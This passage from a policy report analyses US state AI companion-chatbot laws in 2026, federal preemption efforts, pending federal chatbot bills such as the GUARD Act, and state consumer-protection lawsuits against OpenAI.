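|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Signed March 31 | July 1, 2027 | Exempt | Barred, including use of a violation to support a private suit under another law |
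| Nebraska | Signed April 14 | July 1, 2027 | Exempt | None created, but no express bar on using a violation as evidence |
| Georgia | Signed May 11 | July 1, 2027 | Covered if they are companions | None created, but other legal remedies preserved |
| Colorado | Signed May 29 | January 1, 2027 | Probably exempt unless designed for companionship or part of social media | None created |
| Arizona | Vetoed June 19 | Never | Exempt in the version the House passed in February | Barred in the vetoed bill |
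| Hawaii | Signed July 14 | July 14, 2026 | Covered if they are companions | None created, and a claim under consumer law is uncertain |

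## Federal pressure and the approach to enforcement, March to December 2026

State legislators passed their chatbot laws while the federal government was trying to discourage them from regulating AI, including through an executive order President Trump signed in December 2025. The administration also sought *preemption*, in which federal law overrides state law. By early December 2026, neither effort appeared to have blocked any of the five laws.

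### The executive order

The executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) cannot repeal state laws, so it relies on lawsuits and funding conditions. It told the US attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list the laws it considered "onerous". States with a law on the list would lose federal broadband funds not meant for building networks. Agencies also had to consider attaching similar conditions to other grants.

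The order told White House advisers to draft a bill for Congress that could not propose preempting lawful state "child safety protections". The order's sections on lawsuits and broadband money contain no such exception. The exception is therefore narrower than suggested by MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*, which described the order as exempting child-safety measures from its preemption framework.

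The Commerce Department could have listed a chatbot law as onerous. The order directed the department to look for laws that might unconstitutionally compel companies to disclose or report information, and a company could make that objection to yearly reports on crisis referrals. A state could also lose money over an AI law unrelated to chatbots. For example, the order criticises a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, which is separate from the state's chatbot law.

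### Pressure on Republican-led states

In practice the White House focused on broader bills, especially those regulating developers of frontier models (the most advanced AI systems). It sent Utah officials a letter opposing a Republican bill on AI transparency and children's safety. A local advocate told Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) that the letter had doomed the bill. In Florida, the House speaker refused to bring up an AI bill backed by Governor Ron DeSantis and said he shared the White House's view. A Missouri bill on AI liability met resistance because the state risked losing $900 million in broadband money, according to MultiState.

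In early March, 50 Republican state legislators wrote to Trump that they were "deeply concerned" about officials urging states to abandon AI bills, including bills to protect young people.

The White House also pressed legislators in Tennessee and Nebraska to weaken or abandon bills on AI transparency, according to Axios' *Scoop: White House leans on GOP states over AI rules*. Both bills ended up covering only chatbots. Senator Ken Yager, who sponsored the Tennessee bill, told a committee on April 7 that the White House had suggested the change. Nebraska's legislature passed LB 525, which includes chatbot rules, on April 10. None of these accounts describes White House opposition to any of the six bills.

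The administration had good reasons to leave such bills alone. In March it published a framework for federal legislation. *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids* (Tulfo and Liu, 2026) describes the framework as calling for parental tools and for protections against sexual content and encouragement of self-harm. The six bills had similar aims. They also placed most duties on the companies that offer chatbots to the public, which made them less of a threat to frontier developers as such. Utah's broader bill also included child-safety provisions, but these were not enough to protect it.

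MultiState suggested that states were turning to chatbot bills as a safer option. Federal pressure may have had that effect in Tennessee and Nebraska, but it doesn't explain the whole trend. Dozens of chatbot bills were already pending by early February, and the lawsuits over teenagers' deaths had given legislators a separate reason to act.

Georgia's legislators were cautious even with a child safety bill, delaying SB 540's effective date until July 2027 so that Congress could act first. Representative Todd Jones opposed having 50 different sets of rules but said states "can't expect that Congress will move as expeditiously as we would like", according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. The delay leaves Georgia's children without the law's protections for more than a year, but the law takes effect without another vote if Congress does nothing. By early December, more than half the waiting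 period had passed.

### The talks on preemption

In June the White House was negotiating a trade with Congress, according to Axios' *Scoop: White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws*. Congress would preempt some state AI laws, and the White House would support three measures that some legislators wanted: the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act against deepfakes, and age-verification requirements. Free-speech groups objected, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*.

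Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee led the talks. Her spokesperson said the package was not "blanket pre-emption of all laws regulating AI or child safety". By that description, the package could still have preempted some child-safety laws, and it is unclear whether the chatbot laws would have been among them.

A separate House proposal by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. It would probably have little effect on the chatbot laws, since a duty to show a crisis line, for example, regulates how a company offers a chatbot rather than how the model is developed.

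There is no public sign that the June talks produced an agreement. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress and reported that Trump still opposed regulation. Two weeks later, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’: Congress struggles with policies rippling from AI development* (2026) concluded that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections was one on electricity costs.

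The elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to continue, although they think a federal standard is possible. Bills that do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### The federal chatbot bills

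Congress had several chatbot bills before it in 2026. The table gives the latest step that public sources show for each.

| Bill | Main provisions on chatbots | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act (S. 3062) | Bans AI companions for minors and requires age verification | Awaiting a vote by the full Senate in June |
| KIDS Act (H.R. 7757) | Requires notices that a chatbot is artificial and bars it from claiming to be a licensed professional | Passed the House on June 29 |
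| CHATBOT Act (S. 4407) | Requires parental controls | Approved by a Senate committee |
| Youth AI Privacy Act (S. 4199) | Bars companies from training models on minors' personal data | Approved by a Senate committee |
| SAFE KIDS Act (S. 4855) | Sets rules on child safety, privacy and parental control | Introduced in June |

The House passed its package by a wide margin, but it differed from the Senate's versions of some measures, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). A Senate committee advanced four bills of its own in August. Several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) covers the fifth bill in the table,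 by Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff.

The GUARD Act is the strictest of these bills on companions. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, lead the effort to pass it. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on April 30, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley's office.

The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025) originally required an account and an age check for anyone using almost any AI chatbot. The committee's May 2026 version requires them only for AI companions. Companies would have to freeze existing companion accounts until users proved they were adults, and a typed date of birth alone would not be enough. The maximum civil penalty would be $250,000 per violation, up from $100,000.

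Other rules would still apply to nearly all chatbots. Each would have to disclose at the start of every conversation that it is artificial, and none could claim to be a licensed professional. Companies could face criminal fines if they knew, or recklessly ignored, that their chatbot was engaging minors in sexually explicit conduct or inducing them to commit suicide.

The bill's definition of a companion is broader than Oregon's. A chatbot could qualify by simulating an emotional interaction in which the user makes "emotional disclosures", even if it never asks an unprompted question. A general-purpose assistant that consoles a 15-year-old after a break-up might count as a companion, and its operator would then have to exclude her or change how the assistant responds.

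The Chamber of Progress opposed the GUARD Act, arguing that it could keep young people from AI tutors and language-learning bots. The committee's version addresses much of this objection, because the ban applies only to companions and the bill exempts chatbots limited to a narrow purpose. The concern is still reasonable for an open-ended tutor with a persistent, friendly persona.

### What preemption would do to the state laws

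The effect of any federal law on state chatbot laws would depend on whether it set a minimum or a maximum level of protection for users. The GUARD Act mainly sets a minimum. It would not affect the enforcement of any state law "at least as protective" of chatbot users.

The bill does not explain how to compare two laws. Idaho's law lets minors use companions, so it is less protective than the GUARD Act in that respect, but it requires a crisis protocol, which the GUARD Act does not. The clause does not expressly cancel weaker state laws. A court would probably ask whether a company could obey both laws, and a company could easily do so by excluding minors from its companions and keeping a crisis protocol for everyone else.

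Most of the state laws would probably survive the GUARD Act, but some of their provisions would apply less often. Oregon's limits on what a companion can say to a minor would rarely matter if minors could not use companions, though they could still apply when a minor got past the age check. The state's crisis protocol would continue to protect adults.

A federal limit on what states can require would be a greater threat. When a House committee advanced its children's package in March, Democrats told Axios that it contained language limiting states' power to pass stronger laws. The House later passed a compromise version, so that language may have changed. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) reports that the KIDS Act requires notices every three hours. If that became the most a state could require, Georgia could no longer require hourly notices for minors.

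Depending on its wording, a federal maximum could also displace Colorado's requirement to estimate users' ages or injured users' right to sue in Oregon and Washington. Idaho and Nebraska would have less to lose, because their laws already have three-hour notices and no private right of action. Washington's sponsor, Representative Lisa Callan, told Tulfo and Liu she worried that a federal law could weaken what her state had achieved.

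### Which laws are in force

In early December 2026, Hawaii's law was still the only one of the five in force. The duties in Colorado's law begin on January 1, 2027, as do those in Oregon's and Washington's. The laws in Idaho, Nebraska and Georgia take effect on July 1, 2027.

The latest available version of Gluck and Fryc's tracker lists fifteen states that had enacted chatbot laws. That version is undated, but it shows Hawaii's law as signed, so it must be from July 14, 2026 or later. The fifteen include Maine, whose law only requires disclosure, and Utah, whose law covers mental health chatbots. The total is consistent with Eichen and Leong's June count of eleven, which left out Maine, New Hampshire and Utah and preceded the signing of Hawaii's law.

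MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) also counted twelve states with chatbot laws in June, before Hawaii's bill became law, but named only eleven. The tracker shows other bills that had passed at least one chamber in California, New York, Michigan and Pennsylvania. Only the Michigan and Pennsylvania bills could add to the number of states, because California and New York already have chatbot laws.

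Public reports up to early December 2026 do not appear to show any lawsuit under the five new laws, any court challenge to them or any plan to amend them. The lack of enforcement is unsurprising, since only Hawaii's law applies so far. Companies may be waiting until the other laws apply before challenging them. The First Amendment objections that Hawaii's attorney general's office raised remain untested.

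It is unclear whether the rules Colorado's attorney general proposed in August have become final, or whether Georgia's attorney general has begun work on any.

### States sue under older laws

On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. The legislatures of Arizona, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska had passed chatbot bills based on the shared wording, but none of those bills was in force.

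The states relied mainly on general consumer-protection law. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, they allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing and letting harm to minors spread. Arizona's suit also alleges that the company hid design features that foster dependence, such as flattery and human-like behaviour, and that it released an addictive product without adequate age verification. The states are seeking civil penalties, the deletion of data and court orders that could halt some advanced AI testing until OpenAI adds safeguards.

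OpenAI replied that it had "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would keep working with experts to develop more, as *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stricter safeguards and parental controls. The company also said it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

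Consumer-protection law can be a stronger enforcement tool than the new chatbot laws. States used it to win $942 million from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Even split equally among all 50 states, that would be almost $19 million each. Nebraska's chatbot law caps penalties, apart from actual damages, at $500,000 per operator.

The chatbot laws may still make some cases easier to prove. Under consumer-protection law, Nebraska must show that OpenAI deceived people or treated them unfairly. From July 2027, it could sue a covered company simply for having no crisis protocol.

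Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, sued OpenAI less than four months after Governor Hobbs vetoed HB 2311. Mayes did not need a chatbot law to sue, and she challenged the company over age verification, which the bill as introduced did not require. But a lawsuit can take years, and Arizona has no chatbot law to rely on in the meantime.

Also on October 14, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the bankruptcy of Character.AI, the company Megan Garcia had sued over her son's death. They asked that any sale of the business protect children and users' private conversations, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The company had restricted minors' access voluntarily, and the states warned that a buyer could reverse those restrictions. State chatbot laws would limit how a buyer could do this, because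 they apply to whoever operates the service, but most, including Oregon's and Georgia's, would still let it reopen companion chats to minors if it took the required precautions.
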